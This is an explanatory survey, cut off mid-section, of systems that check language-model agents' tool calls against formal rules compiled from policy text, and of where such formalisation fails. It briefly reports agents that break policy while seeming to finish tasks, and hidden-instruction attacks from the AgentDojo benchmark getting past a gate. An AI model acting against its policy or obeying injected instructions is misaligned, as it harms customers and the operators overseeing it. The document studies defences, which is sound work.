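# Language models with formal rule bases and auditable execution traces: gains in reliability and points of failure

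## How the work is divided between a language model and a rule base

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next from patterns in a very large body of writing. Companies now connect these models to booking systems and customer databases and let them work as agents. The model chooses an operation, receives the result, and then chooses the next operation. Most of these agents work under a policy, which here means any text in ordinary language that sets out what is allowed, required or owed. A policy can be a statute, a contract or a company procedure.

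The simplest way to make an agent follow its policy is to paste the policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply it. The alternative is to divide the work between the model and a rule base, a set of formal rules that a program can execute. People translate the policy into these rules, often with a model's help. The model still talks to the customer, plans and proposes actions. A deterministic executor, a program that always gives the same result for the same inputs, applies the rules.

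### One cancellation, handled twice

The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), written for a simulated customer-service test, is a good running example. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot help and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, the agent may cancel if any of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling (health or weather). The refund goes back to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

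Suppose a customer with an uninsured economy ticket asks to cancel and claims to have booked it this morning, but the reservation record shows it was booked 13 days ago. The mismatch in dates comes from one of the test's real tasks, as described on SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a vendor's demonstration page.

A model working alone has the whole policy in its prompt. It asks for the reservation number and issues a tool call, a structured request to an outside program, which returns the record. The model must then notice the date, compare it with the current time, check the four conditions, conclude that none of them holds, and turn down a customer who is pressing for a refund. If it makes a mistake at any of these points and issues the cancellation call, the booking is lost, because the booking system, as the policy itself warns, "does not check that cancellation rules are met". Yu, Kim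 and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe this as the typical failure of agents under a written policy: the agent appears to complete the task but breaks the policy along the way, and the tool executes the call anyway.

A gate is a deterministic executor that sits between the agent and its tools and allows or refuses each proposed call. The conversation runs as before until the model proposes the cancellation, which the gate intercepts. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the host program treats the proposed call as untrusted data, takes a snapshot of the real database, and derives from that snapshot the facts that the rules need. For this customer, the booking is 13 days old and the other three conditions also fail, so the gate refuses regardless of the story about this morning, and the model has to go back to the customer with a different answer.

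Some facts aren't in a database, though. A customer's reason for cancelling, for example, is whatever the customer says it is. Yu and colleagues therefore let their gate collect facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the model's statements.

The gate can also keep an execution trace, an ordered record of the inputs, rules applied, results and actions in one run. Here the trace would contain the proposed call, the booking date from the database, the value of each condition, and the refusal.

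### Predicates, rules and the solver's test

A predicate is a named condition that is true or false of a case, such as "this reservation is business class". With the case filled in, it becomes a fact: Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, give the example Age(Peter, 31), for "Peter's age is 31". A rule connects predicates. In words, the cancellation rule is that the agent may cancel a reservation exactly when the customer has flown no part of it and at least one of the four conditions holds. In logic, for a reservation r:

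MayCancel(r) ↔ ¬Flown(r) ∧ (Within24h(r) ∨ AirlineCancelled(r) ∨ Business(r) ∨ (Insured(r) ∧ CoveredReason(r)))

The sign ↔ stands for "exactly when", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or".

The English names in the formula are only there for human readers. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a formula with its symbols renamed P₁, P₂ and so on is logically identical to the original. The executor has no information about what business class is, so its result depends on whether a person or program has set Business(r) to true or false.

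The sign ↔ is already an interpretation, because the policy allows cancellation "if" any of the conditions is true. A literal translation uses a one-way arrow, which leaves cancellation neither allowed nor forbidden for a booking that fails all four conditions. Human readers supply the missing "only if" without noticing.

A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, also handles arithmetic, which helps with dates and amounts. A solver can test whether a conclusion follows from some premises by checking whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they cannot, the conclusion follows, because no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

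For the customer above, the premises are the rule and five facts: ¬Flown, ¬Within24h, ¬AirlineCancelled, ¬Business and ¬Insured. To test the conclusion ¬MayCancel, the solver receives the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, MayCancel. Under the rule, MayCancel requires at least one of the four alternatives. The facts exclude the first three directly and the fourth because it requires Insured. The formulas therefore contradict each other, so the agent may not cancel.

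If the fact about insurance is missing because part of the record failed to load, the solver finds a consistent situation in which the customer has insurance and a covered reason, so ¬MayCancel no longer follows. MayCancel does not follow either, since the customer might be uninsured. In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the program that does the deduction can therefore return True, False or Uncertain. The logic programming language Prolog, by contrast, normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so the missing record would become "no insurance" and the customer would get a definite refusal because of a loading error.

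### Three uses of the same rules

A rule base can decide a case outright, with the language model at most collecting the facts and wording the reply. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system like this for eligibility questions, such as whether an applicant meets an immigration requirement. Models help to write the rules beforehand, and a deterministic rule engine then decides each applicant's case.

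The rules can also check an answer after the model has produced it. Suppose the model drafts a reply telling the customer that the booking qualifies for a refund. Software translates that claim into a formula, and a solver tests whether it follows from the rules and the facts. The model can still answer in its own way, but this adds another translation that can go wrong.

A gate allows or refuses only the calls an agent issues. Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may *say* from the scope of their gate. If the agent wrongly tells an insured customer with a broken leg that nothing can be done, it issues no call for the gate to refuse. A gate alone therefore protects the airline from improper refunds better than it protects customers from improper refusals.

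### Four sources of error

**The rules misstate the policy.** Under the same airline policy, an agent cannot modify basic economy flights, but customers can change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* reports that models tested in 2026 disagreed on whether a customer may upgrade to economy first and then change the flights. GPT-5 interpreted the upgrade as making the change possible, while Kimi-K2-Thinking interpreted the restriction as still applying after the upgrade. Whoever writes the rule has to choose one interpretation, and the executor then applies it to every customer.

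Correct rules can still give the wrong result when the facts are wrong or missing. In another task on SASY's list, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy reservation after the agent has seen an unrelated business-class reservation in the same customer's name. If the software attaches "business class" to the wrong booking, the rule will allow the cancellation. Olausson and colleagues describe a case with a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge because the translation did not state that Harry is a person.

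**The reasoner applies the rules wrongly.** The conclusion is wrong even though the policy is clear and the facts are right. For example, a model that finds insurance on the record and cancels because of a friend's birthday has checked only half of a condition. Olausson and colleagues found GPT-4 committing the fallacy of inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B". Simpson and colleagues focus on nested exceptions, where a requirement holds unless an exception applies, and something else can override that exception.

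**The plan is bad.** The case study in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) includes a task whose reference solution upgrades a basic economy reservation and then changes its flights. The agent tried to change the flights before upgrading the ticket, and the gate correctly refused, but this did not bring the customer any closer to the new flight. A plan can also be bad when every call is permitted. If two bookings both qualify for cancellation and the agent cancels the wrong one, the gate does not stop it.

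A deterministic executor prevents only errors in applying the rules. Pan and colleagues state that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the rules have been reviewed, the observations match the real database, and every consequential call passes through the gate. Because the executor itself could have a bug, they also proved that their program agrees with an independent definition of the rule language.

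Removing one of the four sources of error changes the kind of errors that remain. In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe a Sudoku example in which a neural network reads the digits and a solver fills the grid, so mistakes in solving disappear and misread digits are left. Simpson and colleagues argue that a rule base moves uncertainty from the moment of decision, where nobody sees it, to the writing of the rules, where people can review it. That seems right, but a misstated rule is wrong for everyone it applies to until someone finds it, whereas a model's slip may affect one customer and not the next.

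### From the British Nationality Act to LLM-Modulo

Rule bases are much older than language models. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog by hand. Under the Act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was a British citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. As a first approximation, they wrote the part about citizen parents as a rule with three variables: a person x is a British citizen if x was born in the U.K. on date y, y is no earlier than the day the Act took effect, and x has a parent z who was a British citizen on date y.

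The program worked backwards from the question to the facts it needed and asked the user for them. A user could type "why" to learn why the program asked a question, or "how" to get an early form of execution trace, the chain of rules behind an answer.

The translation needed repeated revision. A later section allowed children to become legitimate when their parents married, so "z is a parent of x" had to include a date, and every rule with a parent in its conditions had to change. Sergot and colleagues compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can derive theorems rigorously from axioms, they wrote, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves", and this is still the weak point forty years later.

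Later researchers used language models for the translation. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, did this for logic problems stated in ordinary English. Such translation is called formalisation, which *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* defines as turning an informal expression into a well-formed formal one that is equivalent in meaning under a stated criterion. In Logic-LM, the model writes the problem in a symbolic language, one of four kinds of solver works out the answer, and a last step turns the result back into English. If the solver returns an error message, the model revises its formulas. In LINC, the model writes the problem in first-order logic (logic with "all" and "some") for a theorem prover, and the system takes a majority vote over ten attempts.

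Error messages identify malformed formulas, but not well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. In one of LINC's failures, the model used a single predicate to describe a man as a Nazi German politician, so the prover could not derive that he was German.

Both systems wrote new formulas for each question. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a more general scheme in which a language model generates candidate answers or plans and external verifiers check them. Simpson and colleagues think written rules suit this scheme especially well, because rules written once can be used for any number of later decisions, whereas a system that checks generated code or plans starts over each time.

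### The τ²-bench test

Several later studies test their systems on τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer from a hidden script, and the agent has a policy, a set of tools and a database it can reach only through those tools. In one example, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent has to refuse the change, notice that the booking is only 21 hours old, and offer to cancel and rebook.

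Barres and colleagues revised the retail and airline domains and added a telecom support domain, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as one that turns off a phone's airplane mode. The airline domain has 50 tasks, 2,000 reservations, six tools that read data, and six that change it.

In the original design, the scorer compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The benchmark measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark then averages these estimates over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 on that task, a pass^2 of 0.5 and a pass^4 of zero.

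Two weaknesses limit what we can conclude from a score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach the right final database and still break the policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, so task success and compliance should be counted separately. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Annotators who reviewed 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues found simulator errors in 47, and in 13 of those the error was serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task.

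## Turning policy text into executable rules

A gate or a solver needs rules, and an engineer who writes them by hand has to revise them whenever the policy changes. Many recent systems therefore let a language model draft the rules, but the model can get them wrong even when the policy is clear.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, measured how accurately language models translate English into logic, using FOLIO, a collection of short logic problems with reference formulas. They counted a translation as correct if the Z3 solver found it logically equivalent to the reference. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters got between 4% and 43% of the formulas right on the first attempt. Training one of them on selected translations from a larger model raised its score from 16% to 44%. These models are small and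 old, so current models should do better. But the study supplied the predicates in advance, and a model that starts from a raw policy also has to decide which predicates it needs.

### One sentence through the NOMOS compiler

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built for their gate, leaves the model much less freedom. A person first lists the predicates that the gate can evaluate, 34 across the three domains of τ²-bench. For each predicate, the person also records which tools can lift a block based on it and which tool arguments the gate must read to evaluate it.

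The compiler then makes four passes over the policy. First, an ordinary program splits the text into clauses and notes the section each one comes from. Next, a language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds", with the condition taken from the prepared list. The compiler runs this step five times because the model's answers can vary. In the third pass, an ordinary program checks every candidate against the tool descriptions and the person's two tables, and a majority vote over the five runs removes unstable candidates. The last pass writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of everything the compiler repaired or rejected.

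The airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." From this, the model generated a candidate rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` whenever the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The checking program confirmed that the predicate is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool takes the reservation number that the predicate needs. It also confirmed that the rule does not block a tool needed to lift the block and does not conflict with another rule. The rule passed every check and went into the gate as AIR-AUTO-FBD-03.

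The rule is still wrong because the same tool changes both flights and cabins, and the policy allows cabin changes even in basic economy if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. The gate therefore refuses a customer who wants to pay for an upgrade and keep the same flights. Yu and colleagues found this by having a second model review calls that the gate would have refused in otherwise successful conversations. This rule accounted for 15 of the refusals, and all 15 calls changed only the cabin. At least four of the refusals were mistakes. For the other 11 calls, the reviewing model's objections concerned things the rule does not check, such as how the agent had presented the price difference.

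A faithful rule would need a narrower condition, such as "the cabin is basic economy and the proposed flights differ from the booked ones". The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues use as a reference contain the same mistake, so comparing the two rule sets does not reveal it.

A compiled rule can also cover too little. The retail policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any action that updates the database. The compiled version covers six tools but omits `modify_user_address`, so an agent can change a customer's stored address without asking.

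### Prohibitions and preconditions

FBD in the rule's identifier stands for "forbidden". A prohibition blocks a tool while its predicate is true, and a precondition blocks a tool until its predicate is true. If the gate has all the facts, the choice between them makes no difference, because "block while the cabin is basic economy" and "block until the cabin is not basic economy" block the same calls.

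A prohibition and a precondition give different results when a fact is missing. Suppose the agent tries to change a customer's flights without first loading the reservation, so the gate has no record of the cabin. A prohibition on changing basic economy flights lets the call through, because nothing has established that the cabin is basic economy. A precondition requiring a cabin other than basic economy makes the gate refuse the call until the agent loads the reservation.

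For this reason, the compiler favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Even so, nine of the ten airline rules are prohibitions, including those on basic economy and ineligible cancellations. Sankar and colleagues treat missing or malformed data as an error, separate from "false", and refuse any call whose evaluation produces an error, so a condition such as "not basic economy" cannot become true just because the cabin value is missing.

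### Defects in the extracted rules

Over five runs, the model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy. Yu and colleagues counted those that named real tools but could not work as written:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that must run to lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
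| The predicate needs an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and the program cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The compiler rejected 24 of the 29 defective airline candidates and two of the seven defective retail candidates, and repaired the rest. The majority vote removed three more airline candidates and one more retail candidate. Removing 42 airline and 45 retail duplicates from the repeated runs left ten airline rules and five retail rules. Duplicates therefore account for most of the drop from 79 airline candidates to ten rules. No candidate in either domain referred to a nonexistent tool.

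The four retail candidates in the first row all came from one clause, which tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. But the agent authenticates a customer by calling one of two lookup tools, and the rule blocked those too, which no human employee would take the instruction to mean. Under this rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer, so no retail conversation could have progressed.

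The program can repair the rule without interpreting the clause. It removes every tool that can lift the block from the set of tools that the rule blocks. This takes out the two lookup tools and leaves a rule that blocks the other ten until the agent has authenticated the customer.

However, the program checks for such deadlocks one rule at a time. If one rule blocks tool A until B has run and another blocks B until A has run, neither tool can run, but each rule passes the check on its own. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair using their own predicates, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

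The checks are still needed with a stronger model. Yu and colleagues also compiled the airline policy with a frontier model, which proposed 91 candidates. Six had a predicate that needed an argument the tool does not take, and five of those attached the insurance condition for cancellations to the tool that changes baggage. The model also produced an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool. That rule covered all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call.

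Yu and colleagues ran the compiler on a separate batch of candidates with all the checks switched off. It produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not function. With the checks on, it produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function.

A broken rule may block too much or nothing. Yu and colleagues saw a rule block nothing in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. In its workplace-messaging tasks, the compiler attached a prohibition on unknown recipients to tools that have no "recipient" argument. The predicate therefore never became true, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials. After an added check replaced it with a broader predicate that could be evaluated for those tools, no attack succeeded. But the broader predicate also blocked many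 legitimate messages, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57% to 14%.

These checks compare names and arguments, so they cannot find a rule that is well-formed but has the wrong meaning. One telecom clause requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". A development version of the compiled rules blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, and Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over old transcripts.

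The checks also cannot find a rule that the model never proposed. The compiler extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. For example, the retail rules omit the policy's restriction on which payment method may receive a refund.

### What different rule languages can express

A NOMOS rule consists of only one named predicate and a list of tools. The airline's cancellation rule blocks the cancellation tool while `cancellation_ineligible` is true. The four grounds for cancelling are in the hand-written code that evaluates the predicate, not in the rule. The compiler only had to connect the clause to the right predicate and tool, so its low error rate after checking does not show that a model can formalise the four grounds by itself.

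The rule also blocks cancellation when none of the grounds holds, which adds an "only if" that the policy doesn't state. Yu and colleagues call this the contrapositive of the policy sentence, but strictly speaking it is the inverse, which follows only if the list of grounds is complete.

Other systems write the conditions out in a logical language, and the choice of language determines which sentences they can translate.

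**Quantifier-free SMT** uses variables for truth values, numbers and dates, and combines them with arithmetic and "and", "or" and "not". It has no way to say "for every" or "there is". It suits limits and thresholds. The airline's payment limits, for instance, become

certificates ≤ 1 ∧ creditCards ≤ 1 ∧ giftCards ≤ 3

The order of events is harder, because these variables have no built-in notion of time. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses Z3 to check compliance tests for agents, includes a warehouse example in which the agent must check the inventory before it assigns a worker to pick the goods. The translation gives every step its own copy of the variables, up to a fixed number of steps. In simplified form, with Cᵢ for "the agent checks the inventory at step i" and Pᵢ for "the agent assigns a picker at step i", the rule for three steps is

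¬P₁ ∧ (P₂ → C₁) ∧ (P₃ → C₁ ∨ C₂)

A fourth step needs another line, and the formula does not cover anything after its last step.

**Datalog** is a rule language from database research that can follow chains of any length. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it for a policy that forbids sending an email outside the company if untrusted input has influenced the message and the message carries sensitive data. The influence can be indirect. An agent may read a vendor's document, summarise it, pass the summary to another agent, and send an email based on the reply. Part of the policy looks like this, with ":-" for "if" and a comma for "and":

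```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The second line uses `Tainted` to define `Tainted`, so the label passes from the document to the summary, then to the reply and the email, however many steps there are. A quantifier-free formula would have to fix the maximum number of steps in advance. Despite this recursion, evaluation always ends with a single result when the set of facts is finite and no predicate depends on its own negation.

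Like Prolog, Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule is written. A rule that denies a call "if there is no approval" blocks the call when the approval record is missing, but the email rule above allows the message to be sent when a sensitive file lacks its label.

**Cedar** is an access-control language from Amazon Web Services. Each rule permits or forbids certain users to take an action on a resource, sometimes under further conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. A schema lists the users, resources, attributes and actions that the rules may mention. As Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) explain in *AUTOCEDAR*, Cedar also has a tool that translates policies into SMT formulas and can prove that two policies permit exactly the same requests, which no finite set of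 test cases can do.

However, Cedar evaluates each request separately and has no operator for "after", so it cannot by itself enforce a rule such as "The agent may change an order only after it has looked up that order." Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) name this as a limitation for agents that work over several turns in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Their Cedar policy still includes a rule that the agent must have retrieved a patient's record first, which can only work if the surrounding program records earlier calls and adds that information to each request. Part of the rule is then implemented in ordinary code, which Cedar's analysis cannot check.

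**Temporal logic** handles the sentence about orders directly. Sankar and colleagues write their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and add three operators that look back over the history:

- PREVIOUS: the condition held at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- SINCE: a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

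A change to order o requires ONCE(read(o)). "At most one exchange per order" becomes ¬ONCE(exchange(o)). A rule can also limit an operator to a time window, such as a confirmation in the last ten minutes, or to events about the same order, so that looking up one order does not permit a change to another. Such rules take more work to write. The rules for the three τ²-bench domains fill 583 lines of Lean, about half of them for the airline domain. A model drafted them and people corrected them by hand. They cover only the parts of each policy that a gate can enforce on tool calls.

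*Sapien* (2026) handles order differently by describing whole permitted sequences of calls in an extended form of regular expressions (patterns programmers normally use to search text). The agent may make a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence.

Some policy sentences require an action, which a gate that only refuses tool calls cannot perform. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant whose policy says that when it turns on the air conditioning, it must also close any window that is more than 20% open. A gate could only refuse to start the air conditioning until someone closed the window. The compiled rule names the tool that reads the window positions, the fields to check, the comparison "> 20", and a template for the call that closes a window. If the driver's window is 45% open and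 the passenger's is 10% open, the program fills in the template for the driver's window only.

### Drafting Cedar policies with critics and reviewers

NOMOS keeps the model's task small. Two Cedar pipelines instead let the model write complete conditions, and rely on feedback to correct them.

In the pipeline by Mondl and colleagues, a language model writes a Cedar policy from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. An ordinary program, the "hard critic", then checks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions, and rules with no effect. Another language model, the "soft critic", judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text. The first model revises its policy in response to both.

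Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar policy covers more of the 88. As evidence, they replayed recorded runs in which the hand-coded rules had already prevented every violation of those 23 rules. The Cedar policy would still have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with adversarial prompts.

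These numbers are weak evidence that the policy text was translated well. The Cedar policy blocked 94% to 100% of runs in which the agent tried to change a record, including ordinary tasks with no attack. A policy that refused every change would score 100%. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before it changes a record. The block rates also include rules that a model copied from existing server code, which nobody could have derived from the policy text. The study therefore shows that the pipeline produces many working restrictions, but not how many of them refuse the right calls.

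Vatsa and colleagues settle what the policy must allow and refuse before the model writes it. In one example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and the app denies everything else. The model first proposes small pieces: the terms in the schema, a map of which sentence restricts which action, and one condition for each sentence. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.

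A program then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it must not go beyond. For downloads they are

Floor 1: BandMember ∧ ¬Embargo
Floor 2: Producer ∧ ¬Embargo
Ceiling: (BandMember ∧ ¬Embargo) ∨ (Producer ∧ ¬Embargo)

Let L be the set of requests inside at least one floor and U the set inside the ceiling. The policy passes if it allows every request in L and none outside U, or L ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ U. Here the text lists every way to download a track, so L and U are equal and the policy has no leeway. Where the text leaves a case open, L is smaller than U and the model may allow or deny it.

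The model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis tool compares it with these bounds. To demonstrate a failure, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The tool produced a request that the policy wrongly allowed, in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. The system passed this example back to the model with an instruction to tighten the conditions.

This process can only enforce what the reviewer has approved. Suppose the schema gives each user a role, and the condition for the first sentence requires the role "band member". A member of any other band could then download the album. Later checks would not detect the error, because the floors and ceilings use the same role.

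Vatsa and colleagues measured coverage with 316 access requests derived from requirements for a health-records system, a university course-registration system and a conference-management system. The schemas from their pipeline could express 270 of the requests, and the policies decided 268 of those correctly. When the same model wrote the schemas and policies directly, the schemas could express 253 requests, and the policies decided only 109 of those correctly. Nearly all the wrong decisions came from the health-records system, where the model had used such general terms that the policy lost important distinctions. On the other two systems, direct generation decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly, compared with 89 of 89 for the pipeline.

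They also compared generated policies with 200 reference policies, this time supplying the schema. The pipeline's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%), against 132 (66%) for direct generation. Three runs did not finish. In the other 19 cases, the policy passed every check against its own floors and ceilings, but the floors and ceilings were wrong. In 16 of these, the only error was a floor that required the policy to allow something the reference denies.

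The 89% is probably higher than the pipeline would achieve on a typical company document. A language model wrote the 200 requirement texts from structured specifications, so they are more explicit than most real policies. The study also does not measure how well the system works with human reviewers.

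## Policy language that has no exact formal equivalent

The airline's policy expressly allows cabin upgrades, so a careful reader could have corrected the compiled rule that refused them. Other policy sentences have no single correct rule. Two careful readers can write different rules for the same sentence and defend both from the text, and some customers' answers will depend on which rule the executor runs.

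### Five ways a sentence can leave the rule open

Some policy words are vague, such as "promptly" in "The airline answers complaints promptly." Everyone agrees that a reply within an hour is prompt and one after a year is not, but the word sets no exact limit between them. One engineer might set the limit at two days and another at ten, and the two rules would then give different results for a reply on the fifth day. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, found many such terms in Australia's Copyright Act, including "sufficient acknowledgment of the work" and "the ordinary course of a business". Vagueness can be good drafting, because it lets courts apply a law to situations and technologies that the drafters didn't know about.

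A policy can also leave a decision to someone's discretion, as in "A caseworker may extend cash assistance beyond the time limit in cases of hardship." A formal rule could grant the extension to every family below the poverty line, or to every applicant who is too ill to work. A healthy parent with no income would get the extension only under the first rule. Even a precise rule that everyone liked would change the policy, because it would take the decision away from the caseworker. According to *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), Florida's benefits system left the decision to a caseworker, who interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship, and entered the answer into the system.

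Contracts often rely on unwritten assumptions. One confidentiality agreement requires the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer who assumes that the agreement states the purpose might formalise this as a ban on every purpose not stated there. Another might allow whatever purpose the two companies had in mind when they shared the information. If the companies agreed by email how a customer list would be used, the first rule forbids that use and the second permits it.

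Scope is a problem because ordinary sentences have no brackets. "Customers may cancel if they have a business-class ticket or insurance and a medical reason" has two translations:

Business ∨ (Insured ∧ Medical)
(Business ∨ Insured) ∧ Medical

A healthy customer with a business-class ticket may cancel under the first formula but not under the second. Timing causes a similar problem when a basic economy customer upgrades before changing flights, because one rule tests the cabin at booking and another tests the current cabin.

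The last kind of sentence is clearly worded but has exceptions it doesn't state. An example is "On request, the recipient must destroy all copies of the documents." A literal formal version has no exceptions, so it conflicts with a rule exempting documents that a court has ordered the recipient to preserve as soon as such an order arrives. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, point out that lawyers normally read contractual duties as excluding illegal conduct, even when the contract doesn't mention it. The exception comes from the purpose of the contract and the law around it. An engineer can add the exception for court orders once somebody thinks of it, but nobody can list all such exceptions in advance.

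Software can find some of these ambiguities by generating several formalisations and asking the user about a case on which they differ, though the user still has to know the answer. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies this method to descriptions of computer code.

### Hart's open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car counts as one under the rule. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

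Hart gave two reasons why rules leave some cases open. People who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they haven't foreseen. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted it to be quiet and safe, and never weighed a little noise against the pleasure of children with toy cars. When the first child brings a toy car, somebody has to make that choice, and reading the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle it. Hart also thought that a rule-maker who fixed the meaning in advance would decide some of these cases blindly.

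One common reply to the problem of imprecise policy terms is that rule-makers can define them more precisely. Another is that they can let the program decide the clear cases and send the borderline ones to a person. An experiment in *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of both on the phrase "undue hardship". Under US law, student loans normally survive bankruptcy unless repaying them would impose undue hardship on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Escher and colleagues asked 15 teams to build a program that tells debtors how this provision and two related ones apply to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

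Courts have been defining the phrase for decades and have ended up with two tests. Most federal appeals circuits use the Brunner test, under which a debtor must prove three things:

- Repayment would leave the household below a minimal standard of living.
- This situation is likely to last for much of the repayment period.
- The debtor has made a good-faith effort to repay.

Judges in the First and Eighth Circuits weigh the debtor's resources, necessary expenses and any other relevant facts instead of applying the Brunner test. A poor debtor who is likely to stay poor and has made no effort to repay fails the Brunner test but could still win in those two circuits.

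Five of the six teams with a law student tried to make the phrase "minimal standard of living" precise, and their versions were harsher than the law. Several replaced it with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of many debtors who lived above that line. Another version tested whether the debtor would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities. Judges have been more generous and allow for small comforts such as keeping a pet. The definitions gave every debtor a definite answer, but partly by excluding people whom a court might have helped. Six teams are too few to show that lawyers are generally too strict when they write for computers, and Escher and colleagues leave that question open.

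The sixth team's program told debtors with student loans to consult a lawyer, because the law student believed that no program could represent the phrase faithfully. The advice is accurate but of little use to someone who turned to a free online tool because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Referring questions to a person works better in Florida, where the state pays the caseworker.

Referral also depends on someone noticing that "undue hardship" needs judgement, and none of the nine teams without a law student did. Six copied the phrase into a question and left the debtor to answer it. Two used a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. One left out the exception, so its program told everyone with student debt that bankruptcy could not cancel it.

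The two replies work better together. A program could approve the easiest cases automatically, such as a permanently disabled debtor with almost no income, and send everyone else to a person, so that no rigid threshold refuses anybody. This is more expensive, and it doesn't handle exceptions implied by a rule's purpose. An ambulance on an emergency call is clearly a vehicle, so a system that refers only doubtful vehicles to a person would turn it away from Hart's park.

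### What happens when people encode the same law separately

Early projects treated legal coding largely as literal translation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now question this approach. It can be tested by giving several people the same law to code and comparing their programs.

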